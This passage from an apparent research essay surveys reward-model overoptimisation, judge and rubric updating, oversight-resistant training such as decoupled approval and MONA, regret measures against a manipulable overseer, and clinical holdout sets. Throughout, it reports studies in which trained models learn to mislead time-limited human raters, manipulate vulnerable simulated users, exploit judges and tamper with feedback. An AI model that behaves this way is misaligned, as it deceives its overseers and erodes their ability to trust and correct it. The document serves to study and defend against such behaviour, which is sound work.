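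Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 under best-of-*n*. The gold score peaks at 1 when *d* is 2, which means picking the best of about 150 answers. It falls back to 0 when *d* is 4, which would take about 24 million answers, and then becomes negative. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to *n* = 60,000.

They attribute the two constants to two kinds of error. The first is noise in the proxy's score, which means that the highest-scoring answer is chosen partly because its score is too high. If the noise is well-behaved, this slows the rise in the gold score but can't reverse it. The second kind, which makes the gold score fall, occurs on answers unlike any the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were usually better in its training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

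Larger proxies had a smaller β. More training comparisons also helped, but as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out, Gao and colleagues found no equally simple rule for this effect. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that learn directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model.

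Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might break down once models could manipulate the proxy. The curves don't cover Liu and colleagues' refusing model, because its supposedly correct score rose as its answers became useless.

### Updating the judge

Developers can correct a judge's mistakes by retraining it on fresh verdicts about the model's latest answers, if they can afford to collect them. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies for this. Suppose developers divide reinforcement learning into *k* equal rounds and retrain the proxy before each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is

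R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.5, training to a distance of 8 against a single proxy gives a gold score of −0.3, which is worse than not training. Four rounds of distance 2 give a total of 5.2. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail if the rounds became too short.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF on a small language model, training a new judge each round and again using a gold model in place of people. After one round, heavy optimisation pushed the gold score below zero. After four rounds, the score stayed positive in the experiments where each round restarted from the original language model. The best results came from also training each new judge on the comparisons from every round so far. The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and every design still showed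 some overoptimisation after four.

In these studies the gold model never changed, so retraining improved an estimate of a fixed overseer. Developers could do the same for a frozen overseer only if they could still consult it. If the overseer is a user as she was in January, developers can't consult that version of her in June about a kind of answer that didn't exist in January.

Several teams have compared fixed rubrics with rubrics that change during training. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, give the example of a rubric for a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. An answer gets full marks for mentioning that limewater turns milky, even if it adds irrelevant chemistry. In their method, a language model compares answers from the current model with answers from an earlier version, then adds criteria for differences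 that the rubric missed. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this improved results by up to 8% over fixed, human-written rubrics. The added criteria were not used in the final scoring, so the gain didn't come simply from training on the test.

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search for sources and write research reports. They kept an initial set of scoring criteria throughout and added new ones during training. For example, a new criterion could penalise copying passages word for word to make citations look accurate. Without the new criteria, average performance was up to 2 points lower, and the gap widened as training continued.

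The quality of a fixed rubric also mattered. In a shorter experiment with only fixed rubrics, the average rose from 54.7 to 55.6 when a language model wrote the rubrics from memory, and to 56.7 when it searched for information first.

*EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains the rubric writer alongside the model. The writer earns more reward when its criteria separate the model's answers more widely and when they resemble rubrics prepared in advance. The paper reports consistent gains over fixed rubrics, but the same language model judged answers in training and in the final evaluation, so some of the gain could come from learning that judge's weaknesses.

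So far the evidence favours updating the rubric, though the gains over a good fixed one are modest. Updating makes the rubric somewhat less independent of the model, because whoever writes the new criteria has read the model's answers and can be influenced by them. *RubricArmor* (2026) notes that changing rubrics also respond only to behaviour the model has already shown, so it instead simulates exploits and repairs the rubric before training begins.

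Freezing a judge stops its standards from drifting, but it also gives training unlimited time to search out the judge's mistakes.

### People who read the answers

Models can also learn to exploit the mistakes of live human judges. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people with limited time check answers to reading questions and programming problems. After training on human feedback, the models were no better at the tasks but were better at convincing people they were right. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems.

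Williams and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well towards everyone else, so a check on average users would have missed the manipulation.

Neither experiment used the most persuasive AI systems now available. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The study doesn't show that training on ratings makes models persuasive, but it does suggest that a rater who reads an answer before scoring it is exposed to greater persuasive skill than humans have.

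### Separating approval from the action

Some training methods keep a live overseer but reduce what the system can gain by influencing them. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) deals with systems that can corrupt their own feedback. Normally, the overseer rates an action after the system takes it. Under decoupled approval, the system chooses two actions independently, carries out one, and asks the overseer to rate the other.

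Suppose an agent can either work, which the overseer rates 1, or tamper, which the overseer rates 0. Tampering makes every rating read 10. An agent rated on what it has just done gets 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. Now suppose a decoupled agent, which asks about an action chosen independently of the one it carries out, works half the time and tampers half the time. Half of the ratings for each action then read 10. Working averages (1 + 10) ÷ 2, or 5.5, and tampering averages (0 + 10) ÷ 2, or 5, so training favours working.

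The researchers prove that the method gives the right incentives for a certain class of corruption, and they report that it works in simulated three-dimensional worlds where agents can tamper. The class matters because if the agent's action in the example instead persuaded the overseer that tampering was good, only the ratings of tampering would rise. Tampering would then average 5 and working 1. Decoupling also does little for a chatbot whose answers persuade the person rating them, because that person has to read whichever answer they rate.

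*MONA* (2025), short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, addresses plans that take several steps. At each step, the system receives its immediate reward plus the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Training ignores the rewards from later steps. Suppose a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Ordinary training could reward it for writing easy tests that its program will pass. Under MONA, the overseer rates the tests before seeing any results, so a later pass adds nothing to the tests' score.

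Researchers compared ordinary training with MONA in two settings with language models and one with a simple grid world. Ordinary training produced multi-step exploits, and MONA prevented them even when the overseer couldn't have detected them. But a system trained with MONA won't learn a good long-term plan unless the overseer can recognise the value of the plan's early steps.

MONA is meant to leave only single-step exploits, which its designers consider easier to deal with. The exploits that Gao, Mahmoud, Liu and their colleagues observed were of this kind. In their experiments, the judge scored each answer as soon as it was complete, so the models had no later reward to plan for, but they still learned to exploit the judge.

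## Measuring regret against an overseer the learner cannot move

Someone who uses a chatbot for months gets thousands of answers, and each answer can affect how they judge the next. Researchers in online learning, the study of systems that learn while they act, measure such a system by its regret, which is its total loss minus that of the best alternative in a stated comparison set. If the system has changed how its overseer judges, there are several ways to calculate what an alternative would have lost, and whether flattery counts as a mistake can depend on which one is used.

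### Four ways to score the alternatives

Let x_t be the learner's answer in round *t*, and let f_t(x_1, …, x_t) be the loss the actual overseer assigns to it. This loss depends on all the answers so far, because earlier ones may have changed the overseer. Let f_0(x) be the loss a frozen overseer assigns to answer *x*, and let u_t(x) be the loss an unexposed overseer would assign to it in round *t*. If the alternatives are to give the same kind of answer, *y*, in every round, there are four kinds of regret:

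External regret = Σ_t f_t(x_1, …, x_t) − min_y Σ_t f_t(x_1, …, x_{t−1}, y)

Policy regret = Σ_t f_t(x_1, …, x_t) − min_y Σ_t f_t(y, …, y)

Frozen regret = Σ_t f_0(x_t) − min_y Σ_t f_0(y)

Unexposed regret = Σ_t u_t(x_t) − min_y Σ_t u_t(y)

Here min_y means the smallest total that any *y* in the comparison set achieves. If the learner chooses at random, its losses are averages over its choices.

External regret, the usual measure, scores each alternative on the loss functions that actually occurred, so it changes the current answer but leaves the overseer as the learner's real answers have made them. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that this describes an impossible situation, in which the overseer reacts to the learner's real answers while the learner secretly gives different ones. They propose policy regret, which scores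 each alternative on the losses it would have caused. Frozen and unexposed regret instead replace the actual overseer's scores for both the learner and the alternatives.

### One hundred answers

In a hypothetical example, a learner gives either a plain or a flattering answer in each of 100 rounds. The overseer initially assigns a loss of 0.2 to a plain answer and 0.5 to a flattering one. Whenever the previous ten answers were all flattering, the losses become 0.6 for a plain answer and 0.1 for a flattering one.

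A learner that always flatters loses 10 × 0.5 + 90 × 0.1, or 14. The three measures that apply so far compare it with plain answers as follows:

| Measure | Always flattering | Always plain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| External regret | 14 | 56 | −42 |
| Policy regret | 14 | 20 | −6 |
| Frozen regret | 50 | 20 | 30 |

The last column is the learner's regret if plain answers are the only alternative. Adding constant flattery to the comparison set raises external and policy regret to 0, because the learner does exactly as well as that alternative, but leaves frozen regret at 30.

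Under external regret, plain answers lose 10 × 0.2 + 90 × 0.6, or 56, because for 90 rounds they are judged by an overseer who has come to dislike them. If the learner had always answered plainly, it would have lost only 20. So 36 of the 42 points in flattery's favour come from making plain answers look worse. Arora, Dekel and Tewari warn that a learner can cheat this way, lowering its external regret by raising its competitors' losses.

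With both alternatives in the set, a learner that always answers plainly also has an external regret of 0. Each constant strategy looks best to the overseer it has produced, so external regret does not determine which overseer the learner should have produced. By policy regret, the learner should have produced the flattered overseer, because always answering plainly has a policy regret of 20 − 14 = 6.

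*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) defines policy regret in a way that favours flattery even more, scoring each alternative on the stable response it would eventually produce. Constant flattery would then count as losing 0.1 in each of the 100 rounds, or 10 in total, with no extra loss for the ten rounds it takes to win the overseer over.

Now add a change that has nothing to do with the learner. Before round 51 the overseer loses her job, and from then on she wants encouragement more than criticism. Without the system, she would assign 0.7 to a plain answer and 0.3 to a flattering one. An unexposed overseer takes this into account:

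- Always plain: 50 × 0.2 + 50 × 0.7 = 45
- Always flattering: 50 × 0.5 + 50 × 0.3 = 40

The unexposed standard now scores flattery 5 points higher than plain answers, while the frozen one still scores plain answers 20 to 50 points higher than flattery. The learner's actions caused neither difference.

Regret here also depends on which alternatives are in the comparison set. A learner that answers plainly for 50 rounds and then flatters loses only 25 by the unexposed standard. Arora, Dekel and Tewari extend their definitions to alternatives that may switch actions a limited number of times. If one switch is allowed, always flattering has an unexposed regret of 15 and always answering plainly has one of 20, so both are poor choices.

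### Guarantees when the learner cannot affect the losses

A useful guarantee is sublinear, meaning that regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, *T*, so the average regret per round falls towards zero. Ordinary learning algorithms can guarantee this against a frozen or unexposed overseer.

One such algorithm, Hedge, gives each possible answer a weight, initially 1, and chooses answers at random in proportion to their weights. After each round, it multiplies the weight of every answer by e^(−η × loss), where η controls how quickly it learns. The total weight at the end cannot be smaller than the weight of the best constant answer, e^(−ηL*), where L* is that answer's total loss. But the total weight also shrinks whenever the learner does badly. For *N* possible answers and losses between 0 and 1, the two facts together give

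L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

where *L* is the learner's expected total loss. Choosing the best η reduces the right-hand side to √(T × ln N / 2). For two answers and 100 rounds this is about 5.9. Hedge would therefore lose at most about 26 on average by the frozen standard, compared with 50 for constant flattery. By the unexposed standard it would lose at most about 46, even though the algorithm has no warning of the change at round 51.

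Hedge needs the losses of both answers after every round. The Exp3 algorithm needs only the loss of the answer it gave, which researchers call bandit feedback. Its regret bound is √(7TN ln N). Over 100 rounds that is about 31 in total, too weak to be useful here, but over a million rounds it is only about 0.003 per round.

*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), a textbook, gives a Hedge bound whose derivation makes no assumption about where the losses come from, so it holds even if they respond to the learner's earlier choices. In that case, L* is the best alternative's total on the losses that occurred, and the theorem bounds only external regret, which a learner can already keep at 0 by always flattering. If the learner cannot affect the losses, L* is also what the best alternative would actually have lost. External and policy regret are then the same, so the bound limits how much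 the learner could have gained by behaving differently.

Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013) note in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* that several papers report regret growing like √T against "adaptive" adversaries. An adversary is whatever sets the losses, and an adaptive one may respond to the learner's past answers. The √T results use external regret, so they don't contradict the much worse results for policy regret.

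### An overseer who never forgets

Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove that no learner can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every adaptive adversary with unlimited memory. If there are two possible answers, the learner must have a probability of at least one half of giving one of them first. The adversary assigns no loss in the first round. In every later round, it assigns a loss of 1 if the learner opened with that more likely answer and 0 if it didn't.

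Over 100 rounds, the learner's expected loss is at least 99 ÷ 2, or 49.5. Always giving the other answer would have incurred no loss. The expected loss grows in proportion to *T*, and the learner cannot reduce it after its first answer. External regret is zero throughout, because from the second round onwards every answer has the same loss.

The theorem shows that every learner has some overseer it cannot cope with, not that real people bear grudges like this. If the overseer remembers only the last *m* answers, Arora, Dekel and Tewari obtain a sublinear bound by making an ordinary algorithm repeat itself. It picks an answer, gives it for a batch of τ rounds, and learns only from the batch's average loss. If τ is greater than *m*, earlier batches can affect only the first *m* rounds of each new one. If R(J) bounds the ordinary algorithm's external regret over *J* rounds, the batched version's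 policy regret is at most

τ × R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

The first term is the regret from learning over fewer, longer rounds, the second covers the lingering effects of earlier batches, and the third any rounds left over at the end. With Exp3 and a suitable batch length, the total grows like T^(2/3).

For two answers and a memory of ten, the bound over T rounds is about 23 × T^(2/3). Over 100 rounds, this exceeds the largest possible loss, so the bound is uninformative. The bound per round falls to about 0.23 over a million rounds and about 0.023 over a billion.

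Researchers have since shown that the slower rate is mostly unavoidable. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved that, if losses may drift over time, an overseer who remembers two answers can force regret of about T^(2/3) even on a learner that sees the loss of every answer. Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013), in *Bandits with Switching Costs*, proved the same rate, up to logarithmic factors, for bandit feedback with losses in a fixed range. In their setting, the learner incurs an extra loss of 1 whenever it changes its answer. Because the answers' losses rise and fall together, staying with one answer reveals almost nothing about which is better, so the learner has to keep switching and incurring the extra loss. Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, found that the best achievable rate in this setting is lower than that of plain batching by a factor of about log^(2/3) T.

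Another way to avoid the impossibility is to limit how strongly past actions can affect the losses. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) allows unlimited memory as long as the total sensitivity to past actions grows no faster than √T. An overseer who is only slightly suggestible might meet this condition.

### Low policy regret can mean successful manipulation

In the example with plain and flattering answers, the batches that make low policy regret possible also lead the learner to flatter. A learner that chooses between the two at random each round, with even odds, has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving ten flattering answers in a row, so its losses are nearly always 0.2 for plain answers and 0.5 for flattering ones. It will almost certainly settle on plain answers. Over a million rounds, Arora, Dekel and Tewari's method would use batches of about 47 rounds. A flattering batch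 that follows a plain one loses 0.5 in each of its first 10 rounds and 0.1 in each of the other 37. Its average loss is 0.185, already lower than the 0.2 for plain answers. If the next batch is flattering too, its average loss is 0.1.

The setup rewarded changing the overseer from the start, but the first learner did not respond to that incentive. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) calls an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as though it were absent, and warns that a change to the learning algorithm or training regime, such as batching, can reveal it.

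Policy regret doesn't always favour manipulation, however. Suppose a news service's readers trust it after a proper article and distrust it after clickbait. Trusting readers assign a loss of 0.2 to news and 0.1 to clickbait, while distrustful readers assign 0.9 and 0.8. Clickbait always has the lower loss in the current round, so a learner can keep its external regret low only by publishing almost nothing else. Starting with trusting readers, constant clickbait would lose 79.3 over 100 rounds and constant news would lose 20, so policy regret favours constant news.

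No strategy does well by both measures here. In *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) prove that the two kinds of regret can conflict in general but are compatible in games between self-interested players who both use suitably stable learning algorithms. A frozen trusting reader would also choose clickbait, as in Carroll and colleagues' example. Policy regret counts any change that lowers later losses as a gain, whether the learner earned the overseer's trust or wore down her standards.

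Researchers studying performative prediction make a similar choice. In *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022) look for models that perform nearly as well as possible on the data once the models have influenced it. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) also allows outside causes to change the data, and compares the learner with a benchmark that changes over time. Like the unexposed overseer, this benchmark responds to outside change, but it also includes the model's own influence.

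### Influence through future questions

A loss depends on the question as well as the overseer's standard. If s_t is the question in round *t*, the frozen loss is f_0(s_t, x_t). Freezing the overseer fixes f_0, but earlier answers can still affect s_t by changing which questions people ask next.

Suppose a health assistant can give a calm answer or an alarming one. On an everyday question, a frozen judge assigns a loss of 0.2 to a calm answer and 0.3 to an alarming one. An alarming answer makes the user panic, and her next question is about an emergency. A calm answer returns her to everyday questions. Emergency questions are easy to answer acceptably, because "see a doctor" is nearly always reasonable advice, so the judge assigns a loss of 0.1 to a calm answer and 0.05 to an alarming one.

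Over 100 rounds, an assistant that is always calm loses 20, while one that is always alarming loses 0.3 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.25, even though the judge's standard never changes. Calm answers to the questions the alarming assistant faced would have lost 0.2 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.1, so the alarming assistant has no regret against either constant strategy. The calm assistant has none either, because alarming answers to the everyday questions it faced would have lost more. Like external regret, frozen regret measured on the questions that occurred cannot show which questions the assistant should have brought about.

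*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* uses "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change in a system's inputs caused by the system's own behaviour. For example, a recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks may end up with a different population of users who are easier to predict.

A researcher could instead compare whole policies, evaluating each on the questions it would have produced. The available guarantees then depend on how a policy's actions affect those questions. *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions* (Jin, 2023) reports that learners can achieve regret of about √T even with arbitrary losses, provided that a fixed rule determines how actions lead to new situations. If an adversary can change that rule freely, sublinear regret is impossible. The regret bound for Jin's algorithms includes an added term that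 measures how adversarial the changes are. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026) finds that guarantees also weaken less when the adversary controls only a few fixed steps in each episode.

But these guarantees don't remove the incentive to steer. In the health example, the user's questions do follow a fixed rule, so a learner with low regret of this kind would learn that alarming the user lowers its loss. Regret measured on the questions that occurred doesn't account for the steering, and regret measured on the questions each policy would produce rewards it. The calm assistant would score better only if the loss counted the user's panic as a harm.

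### When single errors are cheap

Christiano, who used a coin flip to select decisions for human review, does count such harms in the loss. *Low stakes alignment* describes a setting in which no small number of decisions matters much, so only the system's average behaviour matters, over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. The setting requires that no AI system can quickly corrupt the training process or take control of resources from people.

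Let U_t(y) be the expected utility if the system gives answer *y* at step *t* and behaves as an aligned system would, meaning one that does what people want, at every later step. Let y_t be the system's actual answer and y*_t the aligned system's answer. The total shortfall compared with a system that was aligned throughout is

Σ_t [U_t(y*_t) − U_t(y_t)]

The intermediate terms of the sum cancel because U_t(y_t) and U_{t+1}(y*_{t+1}) are both the value of the same course of events, in which the actual system answers through step *t* and the aligned one answers afterwards. The sum therefore equals the value of being aligned from the start minus the value actually achieved.

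U_t also includes everything an answer leads to later. The panic and changed questions that followed the health assistant's first alarming answer would immediately count against that answer, so steering the user would no longer look harmless. Christiano acknowledges that nobody can calculate these utilities exactly, since it may take years to find out which decision was best. Developers would have to rely on estimates, which a frozen overseer could supply only if it also judged an answer's later effects.

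Christiano aims to keep the total shortfall over T decisions within a constant multiple of ρk√T, where ρ is the most that one decision can matter and k is the delay, in decisions, before the system learns from new data. Ignoring the constant, if ρ is 1 and k is 100, the average shortfall is 0.1 per decision over a million decisions and 0.01 over a hundred million. Standard theory gives such a bound for gradient descent when the loss function is convex, or bowl-shaped. Neural network losses aren't convex, but Christiano expects something similar to hold if the aligned model is easy enough for training to find.

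Retraining limits the regret from early errors only if the data still reflect the right standard. In the earlier example of plain and flattering answers, without the job loss, suppose the learner gives ten flattering answers before developers retrain it. By the frozen standard, each of these errors adds 0.3 to the regret, for a total of 3. Retraining on frozen verdicts would return the learner to plain answers and keep the total at 3. Retraining on the actual overseer's verdicts, which now favour flattery by 0.1 to 0.6, would keep the learner flattering for the remaining 90 rounds and raise the frozen regret to 30.

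The total loss also depends on whether the overseer recovers. In the example, one plain answer restores her original standards, so by her own ratings the corrected learner would lose 5 + 0.6 + 89 × 0.2, or 23.4. If ten flattering answers had changed her permanently, she would give every later plain answer a loss of 0.6, and the total would be 59. The developers could still correct the system, but that would not restore her original standards.

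Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, apply the low-stakes idea to an AI system that does research inside an AI company. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. In this one, developers train the system through debates between AI models, with people or simulated people as judges. They continue this training after release to keep the system's error rate low. The system works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and returns something like a research paper. Developers then reset the data centre.

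Resetting limits how much one session's actions can shape the next session's inputs, but the paper still reaches the developers and can influence what they ask for. Buhl and colleagues also exclude questions that involve value judgements, partly because they expect human judges to be less biased on the rest. They don't think anyone can yet make a strong version of the argument, partly because there is no way to show that a model isn't deliberately avoiding behaviour that training would reward.

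An average is a poor measure when one error can be irreparable. If each of 1,000 decisions carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, the average loss is tiny, but the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) observe that most algorithms with regret guarantees rely on trying every kind of behaviour and on every mistake being recoverable. Their learner maximises the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round and can ask a mentor what to do.

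In general, any such learner provably must either keep asking for help or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of deciding belongs to a class that an ordinary online learner could learn, both regret and the share of rounds in which the learner asks for help can approach zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes the basic rule, which is that the learner acts on its own in situations close to those the mentor has already advised on and asks for help in unfamiliar ones.

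## What unread scoring costs in data and lost use

An unread answer gives developers a score that the answer couldn't have influenced by being read, but nobody can use the answer. If erasure hides a share *e* of *N* answers, developers get *eN* scores and *eN* questions go unanswered. With 1% erasure and a million questions, both figures are 10,000.

Hiding more answers makes the oracle more accurate for everyone else, so somebody has to decide how many people should go without.

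### How many answers to hide

Suppose each hidden answer costs one unit of lost use. Suppose also that an oracle trained on *n* scored answers makes errors that cost 100/*n* units per read answer, so doubling its data halves the damage. The total cost is

n + (N − n) × 100/n

For a million questions, this gives:

| Hidden answers | Cost of hiding them | Cost of errors in the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
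| 1,000 | 1,000 | 99,900 | 100,900 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 9,900 | 19,900 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 900 | 100,900 |

For N questions, the best number of answers to hide is 10√N, which is 10,000 here, and the total loss is then about 20√N. A hundred times as many questions would need only ten times as many hidden answers, and the loss per question would fall from 0.02 to 0.002. The method isn't worthwhile for a service that expects only 100 questions, because even if it hid nearly all of its answers, the remaining ones would be no better than no answer.

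This calculation assumes that every score improves every later answer. If the million questions fell into 1,000 unrelated kinds, the oracle would have to learn each kind from scratch. The best plan would be to hide about 316 of the 1,000 answers of each kind, and the total cost would rise to about 532,000.

It also assumes that the hidden answers come first. If erasure is spread evenly over the million questions, early readers get answers from an oracle that has learned little. If an answer is worth nothing until the oracle has 100 scores, an erasure rate of 1% leads to a total loss of about 65,000. The best constant rate is about 2.3%, with a loss of about 50,000. Hiding answers early reduces the loss, but the scores lose their value if the world changes.

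### Risk scores that change their own data

Medical statisticians have studied this trade-off in detail. A clinical risk score estimates a patient's chance of a bad outcome, and doctors use it to decide whom to treat. The score becomes less accurate as populations and medical practice change, so somebody has to refit it to newer patients, but doctors have already acted on those patients' scores.

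*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a drug that raises the risk of emergency admission to hospital. A score reflects this risk, so doctors take patients off the drug, and fewer of them need emergency care. If analysts then fit a new score to the patients' original prescriptions and later admissions, the drug will look safer than it is. Similarly, a successful vaccination campaign can make influenza look too rare to vaccinate against.

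Repeated refitting can make the estimates swing back and forth. At the hypothetical hospital that treats anyone with a forecast stroke risk above 20%, a score of 30% leads to treatment, which lowers the risk to 10%. The next score is 10%, so nobody gets treated, and the score returns to 30%. Liley and colleagues prove that if the response to scores is milder, the scores can settle at a value that matches the risk after that response.

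The problem remains even if the score settles at a stable value. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2023), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, describe a patient whose risk is 50% untreated and 10% treated, with the amount of treatment depending on the score. The score might settle at 30%, which matches the patient's risk after treatment but leads to milder treatment than a 50% risk calls for.

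A holdout set avoids the bias because doctors treat a randomly chosen group of patients without seeing their scores. Analysts then fit the new score to this group. Patients who received a score but no treatment can't replace the holdout set, because doctors had reasons for leaving them untreated.

### How the cost grows with the population

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues compare holdout sets with two alternatives, never updating the score and refitting it on patients who had scores. They assume that true risks keep changing, without sudden jumps, and that the squared error of a score fitted to *n* patients falls in proportion to 1/*n*. The excess cost per patient is proportional to that squared error, and *N* patients arrive each year, independently of one another.

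If a hospital updates every δ years and uses *n* holdout patients each time, the yearly cost, ignoring constants, is

δN + n/δ + N/n

The first term is the loss from using an out-of-date score, the second is the loss to holdout patients, and the third is the loss from fitting the score to limited data. With a million patients a year, the best plan is to update 100 times a year with 100 holdout patients each time, which makes each term 10,000. In general, with N patients a year, the best holdout size grows like N^(1/3) and the interval between updates shrinks like N^(−1/3). The total loss grows like N^(2/3), so eight times as many patients would raise it only fourfold.

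Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, without holdouts, cost grows at least in proportion to *N*. This holds for never updating the model, for refitting it on patients who had scores, and for any other method whose estimates remain slightly biased on average.

But few hospitals could update a score 100 times a year. If the interval between updates is fixed, the best holdout size grows like √N, but the δN term still makes the total cost grow in proportion to N. Holdouts then lower the cost per patient but don't change how the total scales. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues show that for large populations the cost approaches that of an ideal hospital, which could give every patient a score and still see what would have happened without scores. That hospital's score would also go out of date between updates.

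They argue that no method without holdouts can generally match this, because the records show only what happened while doctors were using the score. If hospitals recorded every treatment and the reasons for it, analysts might be able to subtract the score's influence, but a doctor who decides to operate can seldom say how much the score contributed.

### An estimate for pre-eclampsia

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues then estimated the best holdout size for a real score, ASPRE, which uses information from early pregnancy to identify women who are likely to benefit from aspirin. Aspirin lowers the risk of pre-eclampsia, a complication of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure and can endanger both mother and baby. It also carries a slight risk, so doctors want to give it only to those women.

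For a single update, the total cost is

k₁n + k₂(n) × (N − n)

where k₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score and k₂(n) is the average cost for a patient whose score was fitted to *n* holdout patients. The formula for hidden answers is the special case where k₁ is 1 and k₂(n) is 100/*n*. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that there is a single best holdout size if four conditions hold. The number of holdout patients must not affect ordinary care, more data must always improve the score, each addition must help less than the last, and the score must start out worse than ordinary care but eventually become better.

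They considered a population of 5 million with about 80,000 pregnancies a year and an update every five years, which gives an *N* of about 400,000. Doctors would give aspirin to the 10% of women with the highest estimated risk, and the aim was to minimize cases of pre-eclampsia. One estimation method gave a best holdout size of 10,271 women (90% confidence interval 8,103 to 12,438), with 8,172 expected cases over five years. A more flexible method gave 13,313 women and 8,164 cases, so a difference of about 3,000 women in holdout size went with a difference of only eight expected cases.

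Their figures also imply that the holdout group would have roughly 17 to 32 more cases of pre-eclampsia than if those women had received scores. They put the rate under ordinary care at 2.35% in one place and 2.2% in another, which would mean 9,400 or 8,800 cases if nobody had a score. Using a score with about 10,000 holdouts would therefore prevent between 600 and 1,200 cases.

This is a useful indication of scale but not a measured result, because Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues didn't have the original patient data and used synthetic data to estimate how quickly the score improves. The comparison with ordinary care also doesn't show how much better the updated score would be than the existing one.

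They advise making the holdout set too large rather than too small, because the loss from extra holdout patients grows at most in proportion to their number. In the oracle example, hiding 10,000 too many answers adds the same 5,000 units to the total loss as hiding 5,000 too few.

### Objections to withholding a score

The 17 to 32 additional cases would be women who became ill partly because a hospital withheld a useful tool. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) examines whether this is acceptable. A doctor should normally act in each patient's interest, but a holdout set is meant to help other patients.

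Researchers can usually justify assigning treatments at random in a clinical trial because the medical community is unsure which is better. That justification doesn't apply to an established risk score, because doctors already think it helps and would otherwise have no reason to keep using it.

Defenders of holdout sets reply that every option harms someone. Without updates, the score gets worse for all patients, but refitting it on patients who had scores can hide the danger to those at highest risk. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues go further, arguing that in many circumstances it would be unethical not to use a holdout set.

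Asking for volunteers would respect patients' choices, but volunteers differ from other patients, so a score fitted to them might work badly for everyone else. Random selection without consent avoids this bias but means withholding information that patients might reasonably expect their doctors to have. Chislett and colleagues note that holdout patients can still have any treatment available to other patients. This only partly answers the objection, because a patient may not ask for a treatment if nobody has told her she is at high risk.

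Another option is to randomly assign whole hospitals or regions. Patients in the same place receive the same care, and their doctors can use every tool available there. But the quality of care then depends on where people live, and a few hospitals may not represent the whole country.

Chislett and colleagues think a holdout set could be acceptable for SPARRA, a score that estimates a Scottish patient's risk of emergency admission over the next year. A family doctor considers the score alongside much other information, and withholding it is unlikely to cause immediate harm. But the researchers consider it a gross violation of research ethics to withhold the Epic Sepsis Model's warnings, even with consent. That model checks hospital patients every 15 minutes for signs of sepsis, which can kill quickly.

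Sepsis warnings also show why the average cost isn't enough to decide whether to withhold scores. The danger of an inaccurate sepsis score strengthens the case for collecting good data, but collecting it would expose identifiable patients to the same danger. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept that if withholding even one score is intolerable, k₁ is effectively infinite and hospitals must use a less accurate score. Erasing an oracle's emergency medical advice would be equally hard to defend.

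### Learning from few scores

The figure of 100/*n* per read answer rested on an assumption about how fast the oracle learns. *Minimizing regret with label efficient prediction* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz, 2005) studies what a learner can guarantee without such an assumption when it can ask for the true result only a limited number of times. It proves matching upper and lower bounds on the extra errors caused by this limit.

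The upper bound comes from a small change to Hedge, the algorithm that gives more weight to forecasters with lower losses. Suppose there are *K* forecasters and *T* rounds, and a coin reveals the result of each round with probability *q*. Whenever the learner sees a loss ℓ, it records ℓ/*q*, and otherwise it records 0. The average is right, because q × ℓ/q = ℓ, but the variance is

ℓ² × (1/q − 1)

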